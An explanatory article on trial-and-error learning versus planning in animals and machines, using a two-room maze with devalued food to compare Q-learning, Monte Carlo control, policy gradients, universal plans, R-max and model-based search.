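# Trial-and-Error Learning and Planning: Which Systems Work Out in Advance What Is Best?

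## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An animal or a machine can come to act well through trial-and-error learning or through planning. In trial-and-error learning, the results of past actions change the system, so that it repeats what has worked and drops what has failed. In planning, the system predicts where each of its options would lead and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Psychologists have disputed for more than a century how much of animal behaviour each explains. Engineers build machines of both kinds, mostly within reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical scores. The two are often hard to tell apart from the outside, because a system with enough practice may do exactly what a system that plans would do. The question is which systems work out in advance what is best.

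### A maze with two rooms

A maze has a single junction. The left corridor leads to room A, which holds food worth 1, and the right corridor leads to room B, which holds a different food worth 0.6. An animal or a robot runs the maze many times, tries both corridors, and ends up turning left on nearly every run. Then, outside the maze, it learns that room A's food is spoiled and worth nothing. A rat might learn this by eating some of the food in its home cage and falling ill, and a robot might test a sample. The experimenter then puts the animal or robot back at the junction. Which way does it turn?

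A system that acts on a stored record of how much reward each turn has brought will go left, because nothing has happened at the junction to change that record. A system that predicts which food is at the end of each corridor, and considers that food's current value, will go right.

Only the first run after the news distinguishes the two systems. Both turned left before the news, and a trial-and-error learner that walks into room A and finds bad food will begin to correct itself, so after enough runs both turn right. Good performance in a maze that never changes is therefore weak evidence of planning. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* lists several strategies that can look like planning in an animal, including trial-and-error learning of long-run reward, repeating whatever the animal has done before in the same situation, and strategies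 that rely on working memory.

### Thorndike's law and Craik's model

The law of effect predicts the left turn. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed it in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) as one of two laws that together explain all learning. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection. Under the other law, the law of exercise, repetition also strengthens a connection. To avoid guessing at the animal's feelings, Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve.

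On this account, learning depends heavily on how soon the outcome follows the action. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which a cat turns a button and the door opens one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds later. The cat would learn fastest in the one-second box and would almost certainly never form the habit in the five-hundred-second box. Illness in a home cage comes long after the last left turn and in a different place, so it would be even less able to weaken the bond between the junction and turning left.

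Thorndike also rejected the then-common view that the idea of an act's result tends by itself to produce the act. He accepted that a man who sees others take off their hats in church may think "hat off" and then remove his own, but he analysed the thought as one more situation to which habit has already tied a response. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, this meant that animals formed bonds between stimulus and response and did not come to "expect" anything. The law of effect remains in use. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) calls it foundational to behavioural science, but notes that "strengthening" covers both an increase in rewarded behaviour, which is axiomatic, and a narrowing of its variety, for which the evidence is mixed.

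The right turn fits a proposal by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*. Craik considered the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought, and broke prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates those back into outside events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. Machines can go through the same steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell as the water would. It was a model in Craik's sense because it had a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered, even though it looked nothing like a tide.

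The advantage of a model is that mistakes made in it do little harm. An engineer can use one to reject a weak bridge without sending a train over it. Craik wrote that an organism with a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and respond to situations before they arose. A rat with such a model could imagine running down both corridors before taking a step. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the evidence from the nervous system scanty. He also pointed out that any model, being an analogy, must break down somewhere. For example, if someone had secretly swapped the two foods between the rooms, the rat's model would be out of date, and the rat would turn right and find the spoiled food.

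### Situations, rewards and world models

Reinforcement learning has given both ideas a mathematical form and supplies most of the vocabulary. What Thorndike called a *situation* is now called a *state*, meaning the information available to the system at a given moment, such as that it is standing at the junction or in room A. An *action* is one of the things the system can do there. A *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Both "at the junction, turn left" and "at the junction, turn left nine times in ten" are policies. The rule can be stored as a table, as the connection strengths in a neural network, or as a procedure for searching through possibilities. Planners have policies too, so finding a policy in a system does not show that it lacks foresight.

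A *reward* is the score received after an action. The *return* is the total of later rewards, with distant ones usually discounted, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Suppose that the robot needs two actions to reach food, turning and then walking on, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The turn gives no reward, so the return from turning left is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the return from turning right is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. If the left corridor took five steps longer, the return from turning left would fall to $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, and turning right would be better despite the poorer food.

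Researchers usually bundle these elements into a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that situation $s'$ follows when the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and the discount $\gamma$. Learning then has a single aim, which Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, write as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted return:

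$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible chance outcomes. A trial-and-error learner and a planner can both aim to maximise expected return, so this aim alone does not distinguish them.

The probabilities $P$ describe the maze itself. A *world model* is the system's own version of them, which may be wrong. It can be anything in the system that predicts which situation follows from a given situation and action. For the maze, it needs to contain little more than "left leads to A, right leads to B". What each food is worth is separate knowledge, though some writers count it as part of the model. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, for example, includes both a transition function and a reward function in the model. The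 distinction matters here because the news about room A changes what a food is worth but not where the corridors lead. A robot could have a perfect map of the corridors and still turn left without consulting it at the junction.

*Planning*, finally, is choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several options before acting.

### Predicting, comparing, and acting on the comparison

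A system that works out in advance what is best does three things: it predicts the consequences of its actions, compares options before acting, and acts as it does because of the comparison. A system can do some of these without doing all three.

Kelvin's machine predicted tides but did not make choices. Similarly, a robot might turn left out of habit, predict that it will reach room A, and open its gripper to the right width for the food there. It predicted a consequence of turning left but never considered taking the other corridor.

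Comparison without prediction is a harder case. Imagine a robot that stores two numbers, 0.9 for left and 0.54 for right, and picks the larger. It compares options before acting, and it also predicts in a limited sense, since 0.9 is an estimate of future return. But the number doesn't record which food made the left turn good, so if the robot discovers that one food is spoiled, it can't correct the number from that discovery alone. In the maze, predicting consequences therefore has to mean predicting what will follow, not only how good it will be.

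A system may also be able to predict and compare outcomes while something else produces its action. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe a person who has moved house and can easily plan the new way home, but who gets talking to a friend and turns towards the old address. The person knows the way, but that knowledge did not govern the turn. We should therefore distinguish a system's ability to plan from planning as the cause of a particular act.

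Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a similar standard. They say a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They rightly look for separate evidence of each. Being able to read a coming left turn out of a network's internal activity doesn't show whether the network weighed both corridors or settled on the left by habit a moment earlier. If the network abandons a bad plan, that is evidence of evaluation. To find out whether the plan affects behaviour, someone has to alter it inside the network and see whether the system acts differently.

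Whether a system must meet all these conditions to have a goal is a separate dispute. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that even an agent that only looks up its next action can act with intent.

### Foresight during training and at the moment of choice

A robot can make predictions before it reaches a decision or while it is making one. One robot might use a world model only between runs, simulating trips and adjusting its stored numbers based on the results. At the junction, it would then take the direction with the larger number. Another robot might store no such numbers and make its forecasts at the junction. Bush and colleagues note that researchers use the word "planning" for both, and reserve "decision-time planning" for forecasts made to select the immediate action.

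Spoiling the food is not enough to tell these two robots apart. If the rehearsing robot has a free night between learning that the food has spoiled and its next run, it can simulate going down the left corridor, find worthless food at the end, and lower the number for turning left. In the morning it turns right without predicting anything at the junction. If it had gone back into the maze right after learning about the food, it would have turned left. To find out when a system makes its predictions, an experimenter has to control how much time it gets and what it can do in that time.

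Forecasting at the junction also takes time. In the set-up that Labiosa and Hanna study, every action takes one unit of time, and a plan of $k$ steps takes a further $\alpha k$ units of thinking, where $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how slow the planner is. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, making and carrying out a four-step plan takes six units, while a reactive policy, which maps observations directly to actions, takes four steps in four units. Planning then saves time only if the reactive policy would waste more than two steps. Their reactive policy performs well in situations like those it trained on but may perform badly elsewhere, so they train another policy to decide when to stop and plan, based on a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty.

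Training can also improve forecasting. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes RP1, a system that learns beforehand how to evaluate predicted outcomes and revise a multi-step plan. RP1 still predicts when it makes a choice, but it runs its world model only 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 times for the strongest competing method.

### What "model-free" leaves open

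Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish model-based algorithms, which use an explicit world model, from model-free ones, which adjust a policy or stored values directly from the results of actions. These labels describe how the algorithm works, not necessarily how the finished system chooses, though psychologists often use "model-free" for a way of choosing. Kool and colleagues, for example, describe the model-free strategy as roughly a form of Thorndike's law of effect.

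For a very simple learner the two readings agree. If training can change only one number for left and one for right, the trained learner has two numbers and no map. The readings can differ for a large neural network, because model-free training strengthens whatever internal processing has led to more reward, without limiting what that processing may be. If predicting the next few moves earns more reward than reacting, training can favour a network that predicts. Bush and colleagues report that a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, without any explicit world model, forms plans internally and acts on them.

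Similarly, model-free training can lead language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write out reasoning before they answer. It seems odd that training by reward would encourage this, since a step of thinking earns no reward and changes nothing in the outside world. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, prove in a formal model that taking such a step is equivalent to improving the policy once before continuing to act. Whether thinking emerges at all depends heavily on the policy at the start of training.

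The opposite mismatch also occurs. In one of their experiments, Labiosa and Hanna train the reactive policy to copy a planner's choices, and the system gives the policy more control as it improves. A robot trained this way in the two-room maze would have learned to turn left from a planner that compared both corridors every time. Without further training, it would still turn left after the news about room A.

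## How past outcomes adjust a policy

The number of bad runs a trained robot needs before it stops turning left depends on its learning rule. One of the simplest rules is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) classifies it as model-free.

### The Q-learning rule

A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The number estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The table for the maze has four entries: turning left at the junction, turning right at the junction, and walking on in each of the two corridors. Researchers call such numbers *cached values* because the robot stores them before it needs them.

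The robot looks up the entries for its current situation and takes the action with the largest entry. A robot that always does this is *greedy*. It may keep passing over a better action because it has rarely tried it, so robots in training usually make a small share of their choices at random, perhaps one in ten.

After each action, the robot knows the situation it was in ($s$), what it did ($a$), the reward it received ($R$) and the new situation ($s'$). From these it calculates the *temporal difference error*:

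$$\delta = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The first two terms are a fresh estimate of the return: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. The last term is the old estimate. A positive error means that things went better than the table predicted, and a negative one means that they went worse. The robot then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

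$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $\alpha$ that measured a planner's slowness above). All other entries stay the same. In the basic method, the robot then discards its record of the step, including which situation followed which.

### How credit passes back to earlier actions

Suppose all four entries start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the robot turns left. The turn gives no reward and leads to a corridor whose entry is still 0, so the error is 0 and the entry for turning left doesn't change. Walking on gives a reward of 1, which raises the corridor's entry to 0.5.

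On the second left run, the turn again earns nothing, but it now leads to a corridor worth 0.5. The error is $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, and the entry for turning left rises to 0.225. A third left run raises it to 0.45, and after ten left runs it is about 0.89. It approaches 0.9 as the corridor's entry approaches 1, even though the turn itself never earns a reward. The entry for turning right approaches 0.54 in the same way.

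Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A fixed rate of 0.5 works here only because nothing in the maze depends on chance. If room A were sometimes empty, the value of turning left would keep changing with the results of the last few runs.

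Something similar seems to happen in animals' brains. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes experiments in which Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from neurons that release dopamine. Monkeys learned to press a lever after a light came on, and received a drop of apple juice. At first many of the neurons fired when the juice arrived. With training, they fired at the light and stopped responding to the juice. When the experimenters added another cue one second before the light, the firing moved to that cue. In another experiment, the juice that a cue had predicted did not arrive, and the firing dropped below its normal rate shortly after the juice was due. A temporal difference error behaves in all these ways. However, not every neuron fitted the pattern, and the details of the match depend on how the model represents time.

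### Four runs after the food spoils

Now the robot tests a spoiled sample of room A's food outside the maze. The test changes no entry in its table, so when the robot returns to the junction, it still compares 0.9 with 0.54. The table below shows what a greedy robot does from there, with each new value calculated using the rule above.

| Run | Left and right at the junction | Turn taken | New value of turning left | New value of walking on, left corridor |
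|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.54 | left | 0.9 + 0.5 (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9) = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 (0 − 1) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 and 0.54 | left | 0.9 + 0.5 (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9) = 0.675 | 0.5 + 0.5 (0 − 0.5) = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.675 and 0.54 | left | 0.675 + 0.5 (0 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.675) = 0.45 | 0.25 + 0.5 (0 − 0.25) = 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.45 and 0.54 | right | 0.45 (no change) | 0.125 (no change) |

The robot goes left three more times and turns right on the fourth run. The two entries on the right side stay at 0.54 and 0.6, because the robot doesn't use them on the first three runs and finds exactly what they predict on the fourth.

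The first run doesn't change the value of turning left, because the corridor's entry is still 1 when the robot makes the turn. The robot discovers the bad food only afterwards. A higher learning rate can't remove this delay. Even with $\alpha$ at 1, the robot would go left twice, first to correct the corridor's entry and then to correct the junction's. If each corridor took ten steps to walk, the first ten bad runs would leave the value of turning left unchanged.

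Watkins and Dayan point out that a learner that remembers its experiences can apply the rule to each of them more than once, which would speed up the robot's learning. If the robot replayed its first bad run twice overnight, it would make the same updates as in runs 2 and 3, and would turn right in the morning. It would still need that one bad run, because all its earlier memories of the left corridor end in good food, and replaying them would only confirm the old value.

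The final value of turning left is also wrong, because it stays at 0.45 when the correct value is now 0. A greedy robot never goes left again, so it will never correct this value, and it wouldn't find out if someone put fresh food in room A.

### Monte Carlo control and policy gradients

Other trial-and-error methods recover at different speeds. *Monte Carlo control* updates its values at the end of a run. It adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action and moves the action's stored value towards that total. After the first bad run the total is 0, so the value of turning left falls from 0.9 to $0.9 + 0.5\,(0 - 0.9) = 0.45$, and the robot turns right on the second run. However, the total also depends on chance events after the turn, so in a long task with many such events, a single run may give a poor estimate of the first choice's value.

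*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly and need no table of values. The policy gives each action a probability that depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$ (theta), such as the connection strengths of a neural network. In the simplest version, after a run in which action $a$ in situation $s$ led to a return of $G$, the learner makes the change

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

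The last factor is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the action more probable, so a larger return increases the action's probability more. In the maze, a left turn has a return of 0 after the food spoils, so the whole change is 0 and the robot doesn't become any less likely to turn left. It improves only when it happens to turn right and gets a positive return. If the robot turns left nine times in ten, and its policy has a single adjustable number, one right turn lowers the probability of turning left from 0.90 to about 0.88. Practical versions usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average of recent returns, so that a return of 0 falls below the baseline and makes a left turn less likely.

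All three methods change the policy only after at least one bad run or a lucky right turn. None of them can use the result of the test outside the maze. The devaluation experiments examine whether rats can.

### In what sense a cached value looks ahead

Such a learner gets all its evidence from actions it has taken, but each value it caches is a forecast of return, and the rule that produces the value is a forecasting method. Sutton and Barto note that temporal difference methods could also help to predict the weather, elections or how long people will live, which are predictions that don't involve choosing actions.

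The forecast can also outweigh an immediate reward. Suppose that someone leaves a crumb worth 0.2 just inside the right corridor. Turning right then gives an immediate reward and has a value of $0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74$. Turning left gives no immediate reward but has a value of 0.9, so a trained robot turns left and forgoes the crumb. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats this sensitivity to later rewards as a reason to call such learners agents.

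A Q-value can also differ from the average of past outcomes. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner has to cross a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100 and returns the learner to the start. The learner makes one choice in ten at random. With Q-learning, it comes to prefer the shorter path close to the cliff, even though random steps sometimes take it over the edge and a detour would have scored better. The Q-values are correct for a learner that makes no more random moves, which is behaviour this learner has never fully carried out.

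These forecasts can be badly biased, because Q-learning uses the largest estimate for the next situation, and the largest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Sutton and Barto give an example in which the learner can either stop with no reward or move on to a second situation that offers many actions, each with a random reward averaging −0.1. Stopping is better on average, but early in training some actions have produced high rewards by luck, so the learner strongly prefers to move on.

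Still, the learner predicts only how much reward it will get, not what the reward will be or why it will come. A value of 0.9 for turning left could come from food worth 1 that is always there, or from food worth 2 that is there half the time, and the robot would act the same way in both cases. According to Kool and colleagues, these cached values are quick to retrieve, but the learner has to relearn them through experience after the task changes.

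### A stored reaction for every situation

Designers could fix this by giving the robot a sensor that detects whether room A's food is spoiled. "At the junction, food fresh" and "at the junction, food spoiled" would then be two situations with separate entries. A robot that had trained in both would turn right as soon as the sensor reading changed, without predicting anything. If designers could add a sensor for every fact that matters, a system might never need to plan when it acts.

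*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a *universal plan*, which gives a suitable reaction for each situation that might arise. The robot only has to recognize its current situation and do what the plan prescribes. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered about knocking them over. A classical plan is a sequence of actions from one starting point to one goal, so it fails if something unexpected happens on the way. A planning program works out a universal plan in advance, whereas a Q-learner finds its reactions by trial and error, but both produce a reaction for each situation. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes the idea as a common trade-off in computing, using more memory to respond faster.

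The objection to storing an action for every possible situation is that it takes too much memory. Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that the size of such a plan, called a universal plan, must in general grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Each yes-or-no sensor doubles the number of possible situations, so $n$ sensors give $2^n$ situations, which is 1,024 for ten sensors and more than a billion for thirty. Ginsberg also showed, by counting plans and circuits, that storing the plan as an electronic circuit instead of a table doesn't generally help. If a robot can take any combination of $a$ basic actions, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans, but $g$ logic gates can form at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ different circuits. Having a circuit for every plan therefore requires $g$ to be on the order of $2^n$, even if the robot only decides whether to act.

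Ginsberg also doubted that real decisions depend on only a few facts. If a baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice depends partly on whose baby it is. Ginsberg accepted that stored reactions suit video games and walking, and that a designer can prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, but he held that a robot has to think before it acts in the others.

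David Chapman, whose game-playing program Pengi was among Ginsberg's targets, replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small mechanism can exploit. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and it handled a problem with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ arrangements correctly in every case. It digs out a block by moving whatever is on top to the table, without having to identify the blocks it moves.

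Blockhead is strong evidence that a small controller can handle a huge number of situations. It isn't quite a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, however, because its visual system keeps track of a few marked places in the scene. This gives it some memory, so it can react differently to the same image. Chapman also designed it by hand for this one task, and conceded that Pengi, which has the same architecture, could not handle some kinds of new situation.

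A world of $N$ blocks has roughly $N^N$ situations, but in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) found that universal plans for it grow only as $N^3$. The plans grow more slowly because their rules use variables, so one rule about "the block on top of the one I need" covers every block that might be there.

Structure can't always make a universal plan both small and fast. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) counted a plan as small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They constructed a family of planning problems in which the starting situation encodes a logical formula, and the goal is reachable only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it true. A small, fast universal plan that always reached the goal when it could be reached would determine quickly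 whether any such formula can be made true, which would overturn a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe (that the "polynomial hierarchy" of problem classes does not collapse). Their result covers any mechanism, including Schoppers's variables. The difficulty disappears if either requirement is dropped, because an enormous table can answer quickly and a small planner can find the answer given enough time.

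### What neural networks change

With a neural network, a trial-and-error learner can find structure that Chapman and Schoppers had to build in. Experience of one situation changes only one entry in a table, but a network uses the same connection strengths to produce the values for all situations, so adjusting them after one situation also changes the estimates for similar ones. The network can therefore estimate the value of an action in situations the learner hasn't encountered, and it doesn't need to grow each time the number of possible situations doubles.

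This overcomes the problem raised by Ginsberg's count wherever similar situations call for similar actions, or the network can learn which similarities matter. Butlin describes DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and reached human-level scores on Atari video games. It worked from screen pixels and changes in the score. A table with an entry for every possible screen would have been too large to use. Chess is harder because, as Ginsberg noted, moving one piece by one square can change the best move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) calls memorising the game futile at any scale, and reports that the strongest engines of the time used networks to estimate the value of positions quickly and combined those estimates with search.

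Generalisation also has drawbacks. Watkins and Dayan's proof assumes a look-up table, and they warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly when values are stored in other ways. An adjustment that helps in one place can do damage elsewhere, as when DQN lost its ability to play one game when it trained on another. Jonsson and Bäckström's limit applies to networks as well as tables, so a network of moderate size that answers in a fixed, short time can't solve every planning problem.

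In the maze, what a network can do depends on its input. Suppose its input at the junction describes the food in each room, and it has trained with many foods, some fresh and some spoiled. It might then turn right on the first run after the news, even if it had never encountered that particular food spoiled. If its input shows only the junction, the input is the same as on the last run, so the network will turn left.

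## How a planner chooses before acting

A planning robot can receive the same input at the junction as on its last run and still turn the other way, because it also uses what it knows about the places beyond the junction. The simplest such robot has four parts. A transition model holds the layout of the maze, including which food is at the end of each corridor. A separate list gives the current value of each food to the robot. A search procedure produces sequences of actions, such as "turn left, walk on" and "turn right, walk on", and runs each one through the model. The fourth part compares the predicted returns, and the robot takes the first action of the best sequence.

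### The look-ahead equation

If chance affects what happens, one sequence of actions can end in several ways, and the planner has to average over them. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, gives the usual equation, which in the notation used so far is

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of action $a$ in situation $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The sum covers every situation $s'$ that might follow, weighted by its probability. The "max" means we assume the robot will take the best action available when it gets there, and the star marks values that rest on this assumption. The planner finds the value of that best action by applying the same equation to $s'$, then to the situations after $s'$, until the predictions reach the end of the run.

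The right-hand side looks much like the fresh estimate in Q-learning, $R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. But a planner gets the reward and the possible next situations from its model, and works out the last term by predicting further ahead instead of looking it up. It can therefore revise its estimate for turning left without entering the maze.

Daw points out that planning moves the difficulty from learning to choosing. A model is fairly easy to learn, since the learner only has to track immediate rewards and what follows what. Choosing is harder because the planner has to combine these single steps into long-run predictions.

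### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) describe R-max, a simple algorithm that learns a model and plans with it. They designed it for games against an opponent, but it also applies to a robot acting alone, which they treat as a game whose opponent has only one move.

R-max has a complete model from the start, although at first the model is fiction. In it, every action in every situation earns the highest possible reward, $R_{max}$, and leads to an imaginary situation in which every action goes on earning $R_{max}$. The algorithm marks each pair of a situation and an action as "unknown", and then repeats three steps:

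1. It computes the best policy for the next $T$ steps according to its model, and follows that policy for $T$ steps or until another pair becomes known.
2. It records the reward when it first takes an action in a situation, and it records where the action led each time.
3. Once it has enough records for a pair, it marks the pair as "known", replaces the fictional prediction with the frequencies it has observed, and plans again.

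In the two-room maze, let $R_{max}$ be 1 and $T$ be 2, which is one full run. One record per pair is enough because nothing depends on chance, and this example omits discounting for simplicity. On the first run, both turns have a predicted total of 2. Suppose the robot turns left and gets 0 for the turn, then 1 for walking on. On the second run, the prediction for left is $0 + 1 = 1$, but the prediction for right is still 2, so the robot turns right and gets 0, then 0.6. From the third run onwards, it compares 1 with 0.6 and turns left. The Q-learner needed about ten left runs before its value for that turn was nearly correct.

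R-max always takes the action with the highest value under its model. It needs no separate rule for exploring because the model assigns untried actions values that are too high. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that in any stretch of $T$ steps, the algorithm either earns close to the best achievable reward or has a reasonable chance of trying something unknown. The number of unknown situation-action pairs is finite, so exploration eventually ends. With high probability, R-max gets close to the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of situations, the number of actions and $T$.

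A number that grows polynomially can still be very large. With three situations, a $T$ of 6, a maximum reward of 1 and an error bound of 0.1, the formula requires more than 370 million records of each pair before the pair counts as known. That figure covers worst-case luck, and a practical version would use far fewer records.

### The first run after the news

Now the planning robot tests the spoiled sample outside the maze. On its list of foods, the worth of room A's food drops from 1 to 0, and the transition model stays as it was. At the junction the robot computes

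$$\text{left: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{right: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

and turns right on its first run. The Q-learner went left three more times.

The calculation works because this robot assigns values to foods. R-max, as Brafman and Tennenholtz define it, assigns each reward to an action in a situation, as in "walking on in the left corridor earns 1", and records it only the first time. A test outside the maze would change nothing in that model. Even finding bad food in room A would change nothing, because the algorithm assumes that its environment stays the same and never revises what it has recorded. An R-max robot would therefore go left forever, which is worse than what the Q-learner does. So a robot that searches a world model can still fail the maze test if the model doesn't represent the outcome in a form that new information can change.

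Suppose someone now secretly swaps the far ends of the corridors, so the left one leads to room B and the right one to room A. The robot's list of foods is still correct, but its transition model is wrong. The table shows a planner that, unlike R-max, corrects its model after every run.

| Run | Rooms at the left and right ends, according to the model | Predicted return, left and right | Turn | What the robot finds |
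|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last run before the news | A and B | 0.9 and 0.54 | left | room A, good food |
| First run after the news | A and B | 0 and 0.54 | right | room B |
| First run after the exchange | A and B | 0 and 0.54 | right | room A, spoiled food |
| Second run after the exchange | A and A | 0 and 0 | a tie | room B, if it goes left |
| Later runs, once it has gone left | B and A | 0.54 and 0 | left | room B |

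After the bad run, the robot corrects only the entry for the right corridor. It has no new evidence about the left one, so its model now has both corridors leading to room A, and comparing them gives it no reason to check the left. If it also knew that the two corridors always lead to different rooms, it could infer that room B is on the left and go there on the second run. It could also replan at once if someone showed it the new layout.

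A planner and a trial-and-error learner both need evidence that the corridors have changed before they can respond. But the planner can make full use of a single observation, whereas the Q-learner only partly adjusts its old estimates after each one.

### What looking ahead costs

If a robot has $b$ possible actions at each step and looks $d$ steps ahead, it has $b^d$ sequences to compare. The two-room maze has only two, because the turn is the only real choice. A maze with 30 two-way junctions in a row has $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, and a robot that checked a million sequences a second would take 18 minutes to choose its first move. With 40 junctions, it would take almost 13 days. When outcomes depend on chance, the planner has even more to check, because each action may lead to several situations and it has to follow all of them.

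A planner can save work when different routes pass through the same places. What can happen from a place doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so the planner can work out the value of each place once for each step it looks ahead and reuse the result. Daw notes that the work then grows only in proportion to the number of situations and how many steps ahead the planner looks. For a maze of 1,000 places with two actions in each, looking 30 steps ahead takes about 60,000 calculations. This shortcut fails in chess, which has far too many positions to go through.

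Planners for such problems can't search every possible future, so they may follow only the more promising branches, average over a random sample of futures, or stop the search early and use a stored value for everything beyond that point. According to Daw, stopping early makes the planner insensitive to changes in outcomes that the search didn't reach. Suppose the robot in the maze looks one step ahead, to the left corridor, and then uses that corridor's old cached value of 1. It predicts $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for turning left and goes to room A. Its model is correct, but its search stopped one step short of the food.

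Small errors also accumulate over long predictions. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the rest. The chance of getting five steps right is $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, and the chance of getting twenty right is about 0.36. Raising the accuracy to 99% increases the chance for twenty steps to 0.82, but the chance for a hundred steps is only 0.37.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a bound on how accurate a model has to be. Let $N$ be the number of situations. If the rewards in the model are right and each transition probability is within

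$$\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,R_{max}}$$

of the true one, then the predicted average reward over $T$ steps is off by no more than $\varepsilon$. With 100 situations, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, ten-step predictions are safe if every probability is within 0.0001 of the truth. For hundred-step predictions the margin is 0.00001. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a rougher model will often do.

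A planner can reduce the effect of prediction errors by taking only the first action of its plan and then planning again from wherever it ends up. This stops errors from building up as it moves, but each comparison between plans still depends on long predictions. Searching more widely can lead to a worse choice, because the planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted value, and that prediction is often too high. If a map wrongly shows a gap in a wall, a thorough search for the shortest route will find the one through the gap.

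### Planning as trial and error on a model

The planning robot tries the left and right corridors in its model, then chooses the one that turns out better there. A trial-and-error learner does much the same by physically going down the corridors. Several writers have concluded that planning is a kind of trial and error.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made the most general case, arguing that knowledge grows through "blind variation and selective retention". A system produces candidates without knowledge of which will succeed, tests them, and keeps the ones that pass. If the successful candidate were already known, there would be nothing to find out. A system that can rule out some candidates in advance is using knowledge from earlier trials. On this view, thinking substitutes for trying things out in the world. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, consider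 this form of explanation the one best suited to "phenomena of fit", and a plan that suits its maze seems to be an example.

The claim may be true by definition. If a genuine gain in knowledge means one that nobody could have foreseen, then the search for it must have been blind. Cziko (1995) concedes in *Without Miracles* that the theory can be stated as a tautology, but replies that this wouldn't make it false. Campbell also stated the theory more boldly, as a claim about "all inductive achievements".

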